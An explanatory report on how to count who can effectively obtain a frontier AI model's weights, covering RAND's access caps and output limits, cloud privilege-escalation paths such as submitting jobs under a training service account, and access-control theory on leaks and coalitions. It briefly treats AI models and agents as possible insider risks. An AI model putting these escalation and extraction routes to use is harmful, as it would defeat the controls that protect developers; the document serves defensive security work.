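# Counting who can actually obtain a frontier AI model's weights

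## Authorized access and effective access to model weights

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of an architecture, which is the plan of calculations it performs, and weights, which are the numbers in that plan that are set by training. The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the best of its time) take up terabytes. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, so it matters how many people and machines could copy them. The developer can list the people and services it has approved, but that list leaves out others who may be able to get the weights indirectly, for instance by starting a job that runs under an approved service's name.

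### What a thief gets, and where the copies are

RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, interviewed about thirty security and AI experts on how to protect weights from theft. Its reasons for worrying about weights above all are mostly economic. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and a thief avoids that expense. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can then use the model without usage limits or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back. By RAND's count, at least one and arguably two models that were among the most capable of their time had already leaked irreversibly.

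Access to weights is also easier to count than access to other secrets, because weights are stored on machines whose permission settings an auditor can read. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave the building with it, but can't memorize a terabyte of weights. A later RAND report makes a similar point about algorithmic insights, which are held in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation.

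Counting who can obtain a model's weights is hard because the weights sit on several sets of machines. RAND lists five environments that need protection: the training cluster, the research environment where staff fine-tune (further train) finished models, internal deployment for the company's own use, the servers that answer the public, and installations that a separate organization runs on its own premises. There are also copies outside these planned environments, such as backups, checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and temporary copies that researchers made and forgot, and the security team may not know they exist. RAND cites a breach at Uber in which attackers reached user data through backups in a less secure, non-production environment.

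Any count has to cover every copy of the weights, because someone with no rights on the public-facing servers can still obtain them with permission to read the backup storage. This is one reason RAND's five-level scale of protection, from SL1 (amateur attackers) to SL5 (the most capable states), includes rules about copies. SL2 calls for either blocking stray copies or regularly searching for them, and SL3 calls for a small number of centrally managed storage locations.

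### Accounts, roles and principals

Identity and access management (IAM) controls who may do what on an organization's computers. It works in two steps, which AWS's *How IAM works* describes for Amazon's cloud. The system first matches a credential, such as a password or cryptographic key, to an identity it recognizes. It then allows or refuses the request according to policies, which specify the actions an identity may take, the resources it may take them on, and the conditions that apply.

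Writing a policy for each employee would be tedious, so administrators put accounts into groups and give rights to the group. Counting the lines in a policy therefore does not show how many people have access. One line giving a research group read access could cover three people or three hundred, and in Google's cloud a group can include machine accounts as well as human ones.

"Role" means different things in Google Cloud and AWS. In Google Cloud, a role is a bundle of permissions that an administrator gives to someone. In AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, it is a separate identity that a person or program can take on ("assume") using temporary credentials. The AWS sense matters more here because a person who assumes a role can gain access to new things without any change to their own account.

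A service account gives a piece of software its own identity, and it has no password. In its guidance on securing these accounts, Google Cloud stresses that a service account can hold rights, such as the right to read a storage bucket (a container for files), and that other people can hold rights over the account, including the right to impersonate it. If the bucket contains something sensitive, the guidance treats the account as "effectively as valuable" as the bucket.

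A principal is anything that can hold rights. Examples include a person's account, a service account, a job running on a cluster, an automated pipeline that builds and ships software, and an AI agent (a program built around a model that takes actions with little supervision). Jobs and pipelines belong in the count because the storage system checks the identity attached to a request. A training job can pass that check under its own identity and read the weights with no human present, so whoever controls the job controls that access. A group also holds rights, but it cannot log in, so the count includes its members instead.

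Agents are the newest and least settled entry. Google Cloud's *IAM principals* already includes a type for them, and each agent automatically receives its own identity. At NIST, the American standards agency, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed exploring ways to tell agents from humans and to tie each agent to specific users. They also asked, without answering, how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions may be hard to predict. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, argued for handling models the way companies handle powerful employees, with an identity, limited privileges and logs. The reasoning applies even if the model isn't malicious, because anything capable with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall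 under someone else's control.

The number of principals with access to a model's weights may differ from the number of people with access. One engineer may have an ordinary account, an administrator account and a couple of agents, while a single service account may serve several applications and everyone who runs them. A developer that reports a count of forty should therefore say whether it is counting people, accounts or something else.

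### Querying, running code and copying

A report that forty people have "access to the weights" should also state what those people can do, because the phrase covers at least three different abilities, and the number of people with each can differ widely within the same company.

Every customer can query the model, which means sending it an input and getting its output. Querying doesn't normally give customers the weights, but each output carries a little information about them. Researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with assessments ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

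Researchers run code against a model's weights when they fine-tune it or study its internals. How close this access comes to possession depends on the interface. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight when given its position, which a loop can call repeatedly to copy the whole model. One of RAND's remedies is to let researchers run any code but limit how much data leaves the machine, perhaps to one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to extract a one-terabyte model. But RAND also warns that a copy compressed to four bits per weight can still perform decently, and that a fraction of the weights might be enough to be dangerous, so it advises assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller. Extraction would then take about eight years for one researcher, or ten months for ten researchers pooling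 their quotas, so even a well-designed interface becomes less safe as more people get accounts.

Copying a model's weights means reading out the full file. In RAND's SL3 design, even authorized staff can do this directly only inside an isolated network that nothing electronic may leave, and making an official copy requires approval from several people. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows don't fit this design, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, because they provide full access to the weights. Where researchers use such tools on an ordinary networked machine, anyone allowed to run code on the weights can in practice also copy them.

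A principal has effective access if it can copy the weights through any chain of rights it holds or can acquire. Customers who can only query the model don't have effective access, barring a breakthrough in extracting weights through queries. People who can run code do have it if nothing stops that code from writing the weights somewhere they can fetch them.

### An engineer who is not on the list

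An engineer who has no permission to read the weights may still be able to obtain them if her work involves submitting jobs to the training cluster. Suppose those jobs run as a service account, which is on the authorized list because training requires reading and writing weights. She can then submit a job whose code copies the weights into a folder she can open. The copy succeeds because the cluster checks whether she may submit jobs, while the storage system checks whether the service account may read the weights.

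People can use permissions they already have to gain further access without breaking in. In Kubernetes, a widely used program for running jobs on clusters, permission to create jobs in a namespace (a partition of the cluster) implicitly carries the access of any service account in that namespace, according to *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. Google Cloud describes similar problems. Someone who can edit a pipeline, or log in to a machine, that runs with a service account attached can use the account's permissions without having been granted the right to impersonate it. Someone who can edit the policy on a privileged service account can add themselves to that policy. In Amazon's cloud, the equivalent step is to pass a role to a service, and AWS advises administrators to make sure that users cannot pass a role more powerful than they themselves should have.

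Vendors have closed some of these gaps. Several of Google's services once let users attach a service account to a new resource without checking that they had permission to act as that account. Google Cloud acknowledges that this may have given users "elevated, non-obvious permissions". The services now check for that permission, except in some organizations that still have the old behavior. The check helps prevent accidental access, but it doesn't stop the engineer above if her work involves running jobs as trainer, because she then holds the permission legitimately.

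Better record-keeping would help, and a developer who listed everyone who can act as trainer would have a much better list. The hard part is that somebody would first have to trace who can act as trainer, who can change those people's permissions, who can edit the code they run, and so on.

The nominal count is the number of principals on the authorized list. The effective count is the number with effective access when each acts alone. Suppose the list holds ten people and two service accounts, one of them named "trainer", and each can copy the weights unaided. The nominal count is 12. If thirty other engineers can start jobs as "trainer" and collect the output, the effective count is at least 42, even though the list hasn't changed. The effective count can also be lower than the nominal count, because an approved employee who needs a colleague's sign-off to copy the weights is on the list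 but cannot obtain them alone.

### From a list to a graph

These relationships can be drawn as a graph. Its nodes are principals and resources, such as the engineer, the job, trainer, and the bucket with the weights. An edge is an arrow from one node to another, meaning that control of the first gives control of, or access to, the second. The engineer controls the job, the job acts as trainer, and trainer reads the bucket. This path makes the bucket reachable from the engineer, but the authorized list records only the last arrow, from trainer to the bucket.

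Network defenders have long mapped indirect routes to access. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, a 2015 blog post, gives the example of a server that hundreds of employees log in to. An attacker who takes over that server can steal its users' credentials. One of those users is an administrator on a second machine, where the attacker can steal the credentials of an administrator on the company's most valuable system. Nobody on the first server had direct rights to that system. The post concludes that everything along the path needs as much protection as the asset at the end.

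It also mentions arrows that no permission record contains. Two accounts with the same password are connected regardless of policy, and an unpatched flaw in a machine can suddenly create a new arrow. A count of effective access based only on permission records is therefore usually a lower bound on what a skilled attacker could reach.

### Why the number matters

An adversary could bribe, deceive or threaten anyone in the count. RAND thinks outsiders overestimate how hard this is. Recruiters can hide their identity and motive, and can fit the story to the target. For example, an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast may hear from somebody who claims to want to slow it down. Even a petty criminal can find out where a person lives, so extortion does not require a state's resources. Service accounts cannot be bribed, but many of them authenticate with tokens that work for whoever holds them,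 so anyone who obtains a leaked token gets the account's access.

If each principal had an independent one-in-200 chance of compromise in a year, the chance of at least one compromise among n principals would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 6% for the 12 on the list in the example and 19% for the 42 with effective access. The one-in-200 figure is invented, and real risks are neither equal nor independent. For example, thirty engineers who can all act as trainer share whatever weakness trainer has. Still, over this range the risk grows nearly in proportion to the number of principals, which is the intuition behind proposals to cap that number.

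The thirty unlisted engineers may also pose more risk per person than the ten listed people, because safeguards tend to cover only the people on the list. At SL3, for example, RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights or to sensitive systems. A developer that uses its authorized list to decide whom to screen will miss the unlisted engineers who can start jobs as trainer.

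## Proposed limits on how many people may access weights

RAND's 2024 report gives figures for how many people should have access to a frontier model's weights. The figures are part of SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal hacking groups and a company's disgruntled employees.

### The three caps

RAND proposes a separate limit for each of three kinds of access. At most 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. RAND proposes no numerical limit for other kinds of access.

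| Kind of access | What it allows | Limit at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Sending inputs and getting outputs | None |
| Reviewed functions | Running and fine-tuning the model through functions that the security team has certified | Trusted researchers only, no number |
| Output-limited arbitrary access | Running any code on the weights, with a limit on the data that leaves | 100 people |
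| Direct access on an isolated network | Reading the weights freely, with no electronic way out | 50 people |
| Copying | Making official copies of the weights | 20 people |
| Editing the interface code | Changing the software between users and the weights | No number, but two approvals and a security review |

One person could belong to several of these groups. If the 20 are among the 50, and the 50 among the 100, the caps allow 100 people in all. If the groups don't overlap, the caps allow 170.

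RAND adds that no one should have persistent access to the weights. For example, permissions should lapse unless someone renews them. This keeps the list short on any given day but leaves open how to count people over time. If a company gives copying rights to a different twenty people each quarter, it never exceeds the cap, yet 80 people will have held those rights by the end of the year. Any one of them could have stolen the weights by copying them once.

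No third-party service may have access either. This rule is hard to apply because RAND lets a developer keep SL3 weights with a cloud provider, on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other customer shares. Some of the provider's administrators may be able to reach those machines without appearing on the developer's access list. A separate rule partly covers them by requiring any supplier whose employees, code or services could access sensitive material to match the developer's security.

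RAND offers the benchmarks for calibration, as a rough guide to which measures go with which level of protection, and says they "do not represent a standard." A company with 130 people on the output-limited interface has broken no rule, and may have compensated for the larger group in another way. RAND also gives no calculation behind the numbers, so there is no reason to think that much changes between 20 people and 21.

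### People, accounts and editors

All three caps count people, but for the output-limited interface RAND also sets a hard limit on how many "accounts or identities" receive the monthly quota of one gigabyte. Its example is 50 accounts, half the number of people it allows to use this kind of interface. Perhaps only some users would get their own quota, but RAND doesn't explain the difference.

Whether a limit counts people or accounts matters because each quota belongs to an account. An engineer with two AI agents could have three quotas, while thirty engineers using one service account could share a single quota. RAND forbids staff to share accounts even at SL1, which brings the number of accounts closer to the number of people. That rule doesn't determine how to count service accounts or agents.

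Accounts are the better unit for limiting how much data leaves, since every account with a quota adds to the total. To judge how many employees a spy could bribe or threaten, it is better to count people. A developer that wants to control both would need to report both counts.

Neither unit covers the engineers who maintain the interface. RAND counts any edit to the interface code as a sensitive interaction, like access to the weights. At least two people must approve each change, and security staff must review it. But RAND doesn't say how many people may propose or approve changes. Someone who gets a bad change past the reviewers could remove the output limit for everyone.

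If sixty engineers can edit the code and approve each other's edits, any two of them could push through a harmful change that the security reviewer missed. Sixty people form 1,770 such pairs. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices can't propose and approve a change overnight. The delay makes each pair less dangerous but doesn't reduce the number of pairs.

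### A list or an ability

A developer's nominal count may be within a cap that its effective count exceeds. In the earlier example, the ten people on the list are well within the cap of 20 for copying, but another thirty engineers can start jobs as "trainer", so 40 people are able to copy the weights.

RAND's wording suggests that this cap applies to the effective count, since it limits "the ability to make copies of the weights". But each official copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, so if that control works, no one can make a copy alone and the effective count is zero. The 20 are then the people who may take part in making a copy. Anyone who can get around the approval step belongs in the effective count, whether or not they are among the 20.

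The cap of 100 reads more naturally as a limit on the number of listed users, because RAND introduces it by restricting flexible interfaces to people "with a concrete need". These people aren't supposed to be able to obtain the weights at all. A developer could still count everyone with effective access to the interface, including anyone who can submit code under a listed user's identity.

The cap of 50 is also closer to a list, but locks and searches enforce much of it. An engineer can't reach an isolated network by changing a cloud permission. She would have to enter the room and then get a storage device past the people checking for one. The nominal and effective counts should therefore be closer than for a cluster on the company network, though the effective count should also include whoever controls entry to the room.

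RAND's summary of SL3 refers to reducing the number of people with "authorized access", which suggests that RAND meant all three caps to apply to lists of authorized people. The effective count fits the purpose of the caps better, since a thief could bribe any employee who can obtain the weights, whether or not that employee is on a list.

### The argument over the low tens

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how few people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorized people falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not say how many experts held each view. Its own figures fall between the two positions, limiting the number of people who may copy the weights to the low tens and setting two much higher limits for other access.

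A developer could disprove the claim that the cut is infeasible by running its research with only twenty people allowed to access the weights. Whether the cut is necessary depends on whether other measures can stop an insider from taking the weights.

RAND replies that more constrained interfaces can greatly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. For fine-tuning, it suggests giving researchers two functions. The first takes numerical inputs, runs the model forward, and returns the final layer's results. The second takes gradients for the final layer (numbers that show how a change there would affect the training goal) and works backward to return gradients for the inputs. Researchers could use these functions for reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning without opening the file of weights.

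The security team would have to choose these functions carefully. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function (a measure of the model's error) the user supplies. But if the functions are safe, a hundred researchers can keep working while only a few people can copy the weights. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from what each expert meant by access. A limit of twenty people is easier to justify if it applies only to full access than if it applies to everyone doing research on the model.

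### Limiting output instead of people

An output limit makes each person's access less dangerous because it slows theft. If an attacker needs S gigabytes and controls k accounts, each with a quota of q gigabytes a month, the theft takes S/(kq) months. The earlier one-terabyte model has an effective size of 100 gigabytes. With a quota of one gigabyte a month, stealing it would take about eight years with one account, two months with 50 accounts, and one month if all 100 people allowed on the interface had a quota and took part.

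A quota for each person protects well against one bad employee but poorly against an attacker who controls many accounts at once, perhaps by taking over the system that issues them. This is a good reason to set a hard limit on the number of accounts.

RAND suggests limiting the total output of all users combined to less than about 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. At that rate, stealing 100 gigabytes would take ten years, no matter how many users colluded. Adding users would only reduce each user's share. This is the best argument against needing to cut the number of people with access to the low tens.

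RAND's two examples are inconsistent, though. Fifty accounts with a quota of one gigabyte a month each could take out 600 gigabytes a year, sixty times the suggested total for a one-terabyte model. They would stay within 1% only if the model took up at least 60 terabytes. A developer that adopted the quotas without the total limit would get much less protection than the 1% figure implies.

A total limit also gives power to whoever can raise it. If the limit is a software setting, the people who can edit it matter more than the people who use the interface. At SL4, RAND moves the limit into hardware, for example by using cables that can carry only so much data, and applies it to every connection. An attacker then has to reach the equipment to change the limit.

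The experts also argued heatedly about output limits, which RAND partly relies on to ease another disagreement. Some told RAND that the limits are extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it.

Such a limit could greatly restrict use of a model. RAND's example for SL4 is a total output of 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four bytes per token, shared among all the users of an installation. A company serving the public could run many installations, each with its own limit, but an attacker who reached several could take a different part of the weights from each. The limit should be less restrictive for internal research, where staff can often analyze results next to the model and send out only a summary. RAND says that setting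 the threshold accurately needs more research, and that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### What newer documents require

Later proposals have mostly moved away from headcounts. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is trying to make SL5, the top of RAND's scale, achievable by 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it says it thinks companies on the default path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

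The project's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets no limit on how many people may access weights. It relies on clearance instead, and assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels according to its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. The top level is for custodians of the weights. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian.

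The levels also depend on access to infrastructure, so they can cover an administrator who has no permission to read the weights but controls a system that protects them. In this respect, the draft reflects effective access better than a list of authorized readers does.

Thiergart and colleagues also remove most of the need for RAND's cap of 100. They ban interactive coding in the isolated networks that hold the weights, and allow only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. A physical limit on outgoing data applies even if all the other safeguards fail. They leave the size of that limit as an open question, and the whole approach depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need. They point out that an attacker may get data out by combining several authorized operations that are each harmless, and that current commercial AI chips have no mechanism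 to prevent this.

The lack of a limit on the number of people with access is only weak evidence that the drafters reject one, because this first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, whereas a company can shorten an access list in a day.

RAND's newer report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Its central principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing up a company's information so that fewer people know all of it. People get access only to what they need to know, and the summary gives no target number of people. As in 2024, the framework is conditional. It describes what it would probably take to protect a given insight from a given adversary, and leaves companies to decide which insights deserve that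 protection.

Protecting insights depends more on need-to-know restrictions because output limits can't contain them. An insight may fit in a few lines of code, which would pass through even a very slow connection in seconds. The newer report leaves the caps on weight access in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a company to meet a suitable security level for its weights first and then add protections for insights, partly because access to the weights can reveal some of the insights that went into them.

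Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers of general-purpose AI authorize only the software and people that require access to unreleased weights, and check those authorizations at least every six months. They also limit the number of people whose access doesn't go through a hardened interface, such as one with an output limit. The code gives no figure, so a developer could set the limit at 20 people or at 500. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, and developers who don't follow it may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

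Including software in the authorization rule avoids one of the gaps in RAND's caps, which count only people. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also treats AI models as possible insider threats. But the numerical limit still applies only to people, so a developer could meet it while giving access to any number of agents that needed it.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* comes closest to covering effective access in its rule on background checks, which applies to employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access. The thirty unlisted engineers who can start jobs as "trainer" would plausibly need checks under this rule. The code doesn't define "might reasonably obtain", so each developer has to decide how many steps away from the weights an employee can be and still need a check.

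## What theory says can be computed about who can gain access

To count everyone who could obtain a model's weights, a developer has to consider every way its permissions can change. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Under reasonable assumptions, a program can quickly find each person who could gain access alone. Finding the smallest group who could gain access together is much harder. Without any assumptions, no program can answer such questions for every system.

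### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a running program), each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects have columns too, because one subject can hold rights over another. For the engineer who can run jobs as trainer, the matrix might look like this:

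| | Engineer | trainer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | | indirect | |
| **trainer** | | | read |

The matrix changes only through commands that the system's designers fix in advance. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they all are, carries out a list of simple operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone the right to read it.

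Another of the paper's examples applies to the engineer. The command checks that she has the "indirect" right over trainer and that trainer can read the weights. It then adds "read" to her cell for the weights and immediately deletes it. The matrix is the same before and after, but she could have copied the file in between.

The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell of the matrix that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak, even if the right disappears a moment later. Since an owner can always give a right away, they suggest first removing from the matrix any subjects trusted not to do so.

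To count the people who can obtain the weights, a developer needs to ask about one subject and one object at a time. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li distinguish six versions of the question and attribute errors in the 1976 paper partly to confusing them. Under the original definition, a system is unsafe even if somebody only loses a right and gets it back. Tripunitara and Li prefer to ask whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start, but they also require it to last beyond the command that added it. That requirement suits many systems but not model weights, because an engineer needs the right only long enough to copy them.

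### Why no program can answer every case

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a current state that determines what it does next. No program can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

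An access matrix can imitate any Turing machine. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its subject holds over itself. The machine's state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the head's position.

Suppose a Turing machine in state q reads X, writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command checks that a subject has the rights q and X over itself and that its left neighbor owns it. The command then replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives the neighbor the right p over itself. If the head moves past the last cell used so far, another command creates a subject for the new cell. The right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state, so a program that could always decide safety could also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no program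 can do.

Tripunitara and Li show that even when the subject and object are named, as in "could this engineer ever gain the right to read this file?", the question is undecidable in general, at least for the version in which the right has to last.

A developer can still answer the question for its own systems by keeping its rules for changing permissions simple enough to analyze. Harrison and colleagues compare the general problem to one in programming languages, where no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people design languages whose grammars they can prove unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues worked out some restricted cases, and UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017), from a computer security course, lists others.

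| Restriction | Can a program always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything, and check at most two rights | No |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything, and check only one right | Yes |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, and quickly for any fixed set of commands |
| Commands never create anything | Yes, but it may take impractically long |

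The single-operation case is too limited for real use, since such a system can't create a file and make somebody its owner in one step. The last row matters more in practice because any real computer can hold only a limited number of accounts and files. Safety is therefore decidable in principle, but that limit alone doesn't make the answer quick to find.

### Taking and granting

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, fixed a small set of rules and found a fast test for them. Their take-grant model is a graph of subjects, which can act, and objects, which cannot. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, uses four rules:

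- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that the node holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over a node can give it any right that the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights over a node.

An engineer who can act as trainer has a take right over it, so she can take trainer's right to read the weights.

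Rights can also travel against the direction of the arrows. Suppose Ana can read the weights and has a take right over Ben's account, while Ben has no rights over hers. Ben creates an empty account, over which he has both take and grant rights. Ana takes the grant right from Ben and uses it to give the new account her right to read the weights. Ben then takes the read right from that account.

Because of this trick, subjects connected by take or grant edges can share any right that one of them holds, whichever way the edges point. Snyder calls a group of subjects connected this way an island. Two islands can also share rights across a bridge, which is a path through passive objects that follows one of a few patterns. The simplest bridge is a chain of take edges from a subject in one island to a subject in the other.

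To test whether Ben could ever get a right, a program looks for a chain of islands and bridges from him to somebody who can take the right from a holder. If Ben's account were a passive object, the chain would instead have to start from a subject who could pass the right to it. The program can group the subjects into islands and follow the bridge patterns without trying out sequences of rules. It examines each edge only a few times, so its running time grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges, even though subjects can create any number of new nodes.

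However, the test assumes that everyone cooperates. Ben passes it, although he can't get the weights unless Ana helps. A developer that counted everyone who passed would often count most of the company.

### Theft and conspiracy

Snyder also defined theft, in which someone gains a right that no original owner grants. A thief must be able to acquire a take right over an owner, and the thief's account must be able to receive the stolen right. The owner may still help unwittingly, for example if an attacker tricks her into granting a take right over another account that leads back to hers. All the other subjects may cooperate fully, so this test still doesn't identify the people who can act alone.

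Snyder's conspiracy result is more useful for counting because it gives the smallest number of subjects who must act for a right to reach a particular person. He first finds each subject's access set, which contains the subject and every node that it can take from or grant to through a chain of take rights. He then draws a second graph, in which two subjects are connected if their access sets overlap in a way that lets one pass rights to the other. The overlap doesn't count if both can only put rights into the shared node, or both can only take them out.

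The smallest conspiracy consists of the subjects on the shortest path in this second graph. The path starts at the recipient or a subject who can deliver the right to the recipient, and ends at a holder or a subject who can take the right from a holder. Ben needs a conspiracy of two, himself and Ana. Building the second graph is the slow part, because a program may have to compare every pair of subjects.

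Someone acting alone can obtain the right only if she already has it or a chain of take rights leads from her account to a holder. Her grant rights over other people's accounts don't help her, and neither do other people's grant rights over hers, since those people would have to use them. The effective count in this model is the number of subjects who meet either condition.

A person can also get the weights without the right to read them, because a colleague can send a copy. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, call this de facto transfer, and call acquiring the right itself de jure transfer. Stealing the weights requires only de facto transfer. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, worked out how many actors are needed to share information, and used the result to narrow down who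 could have participated in a theft.

### Assuming that attackers never lose ground

Real systems have more varied rules than take and grant. To analyze them quickly, researchers often assume that gaining one right or capability never removes another, a property called monotonicity. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) applied this assumption to attacks on computer networks.

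They contrast it with an earlier study that used a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. Analyzing a network with five machines and eight kinds of attack took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The network's state consisted of 229 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the attacker controls a given machine. In principle, these facts can combine in 2²²⁹ ways. But if facts can only change from false to true, each can change only once, and a program needs just one node per fact.

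The program starts with the facts that are initially true. It applies every attack whose preconditions are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Since each round except the last adds at least one fact, the search has to end.

Ammann and colleagues admit that some attacks aren't monotonic. One of their examples crashes the login service it exploits, so the attacker can't use that service again. They treat it as monotonic anyway, because an attacker who has taken over the machine can usually restart the service. They don't model an attacker being caught, which could end the attack.

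With permissions, monotonicity can make the count too high. Suppose a company automatically revokes a person's access to the encrypted weights when she gains access to the key. A monotonic search assumes she keeps both. For weights, this is often the safer assumption, because she may have copied the encrypted file before losing access.

Monotonicity alone isn't enough if people can keep creating accounts, as the second row of the earlier table shows. One remedy is to use a single imaginary account, with their combined rights, to represent all the accounts of a certain kind that someone might create. This limits the number of facts but can make the count too high.

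### Steps that need two things at once

Each step on the engineer's route to the weights has only one prerequisite. When this is true of every step, a single search finds everyone who can obtain the weights. The search starts at the weights and marks each node with an edge into them, then each node with an edge into a marked node, and so on. It examines each edge once, and the effective count is the number of marked principals.

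A backward search can mark too many people when access requires two things at once. Suppose Priya can reach the encrypted weights but not the key, and Tom can reach the key but not the weights. The search marks them both, although neither can obtain usable weights alone. It is still useful for ruling people out, because anyone it leaves unmarked has no route at all.

To settle the remaining cases, the program can search forward from each marked principal separately. It starts with what that principal controls and applies a step only when all the step's conditions are met. If the program keeps count of each step's unmet conditions, one search takes time proportional to the size of the graph. For 5,000 principals and a million edges, the searches take about five billion edge checks in total, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes.

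Whether we count people or accounts matters here too. *SkyEye* (2025), which presents a tool for mapping permissions in Amazon's cloud, points out that several principals together may hold all the permissions an attack needs when none of them does alone. If Priya also had an administrator account that could reach the key, she could obtain the weights even though neither of her accounts could alone. To count people, the program has to start each search with all of a person's accounts.

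Finding the fewest steps someone needs to reach the weights can be much harder than finding whether she can reach them at all. It is an ordinary shortest-path problem when each step has a single prerequisite, but when a step can require several conditions together, it is NP-hard in general, according to *Assembly in Directed Hypergraphs* (2025). No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. A rule that covered everyone within five steps of the weights would therefore need to define a step carefully.

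### Finding the smallest coalition

Finding the smallest coalition that can obtain the weights is also NP-hard when there are joint conditions. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) proves a general version for diagrams that combine attack steps with "and" and "or". The proof shows that anyone who could always find the smallest successful attack could also solve satisfiability, the hard problem of setting a list of variables to true or false so that a set of conditions all hold.

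The idea works with a decryption key split into pieces. Take three variables, A, B and C, and two conditions, "A is true or B is false" and "B is true or C is true". Imagine six employees, one for each possible setting: A-true, A-false, B-true, B-false, C-true and C-false. The key has five pieces:

- Three pieces correspond to the variables. Both A employees can reach the A piece, and likewise for B and C.
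- One piece corresponds to the condition "A is true or B is false", and only A-true and B-false can reach it.
- One piece corresponds to the condition "B is true or C is true", and only B-true and C-true can reach it.

Any coalition needs at least three people to collect the three variable pieces. A coalition of exactly three must have one A, one B and one C employee, so it sets every variable to true or false. If it also has the other two pieces, those settings meet both conditions. A-true, B-true and C-false are one such coalition. The same construction works for any number of variables and conditions, so a fast way to find the smallest coalition would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

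Snyder could use a shortest path because a right in the take-grant model travels along a single chain of people. When a key has several pieces, different people can collect them along separate routes, and one person may help with several pieces. The program therefore has to consider combinations of people.

A program can easily find a minimal coalition, one that fails if any member leaves. It can start with everyone in the company and drop people one at a time, keeping only those without whom the rest would fail. But it may end up with a group of ten when a different group of two would have been enough. Ammann and colleagues make the same distinction for attacks. Finding a minimal attack takes little computation, but finding one with the fewest steps is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class NP.

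A program can test every group of a small, fixed size. Among 5,000 principals there are about 12.5 million pairs. If the graph has a million edges and a processor checks a billion edges a second, testing every pair would take about three and a half hours. Testing the roughly 21 billion groups of three would take about eight months, though many processors could share the work. A developer could therefore check whether any two people can obtain the weights together, which is the relevant question if its main safeguard is approval by a second person.

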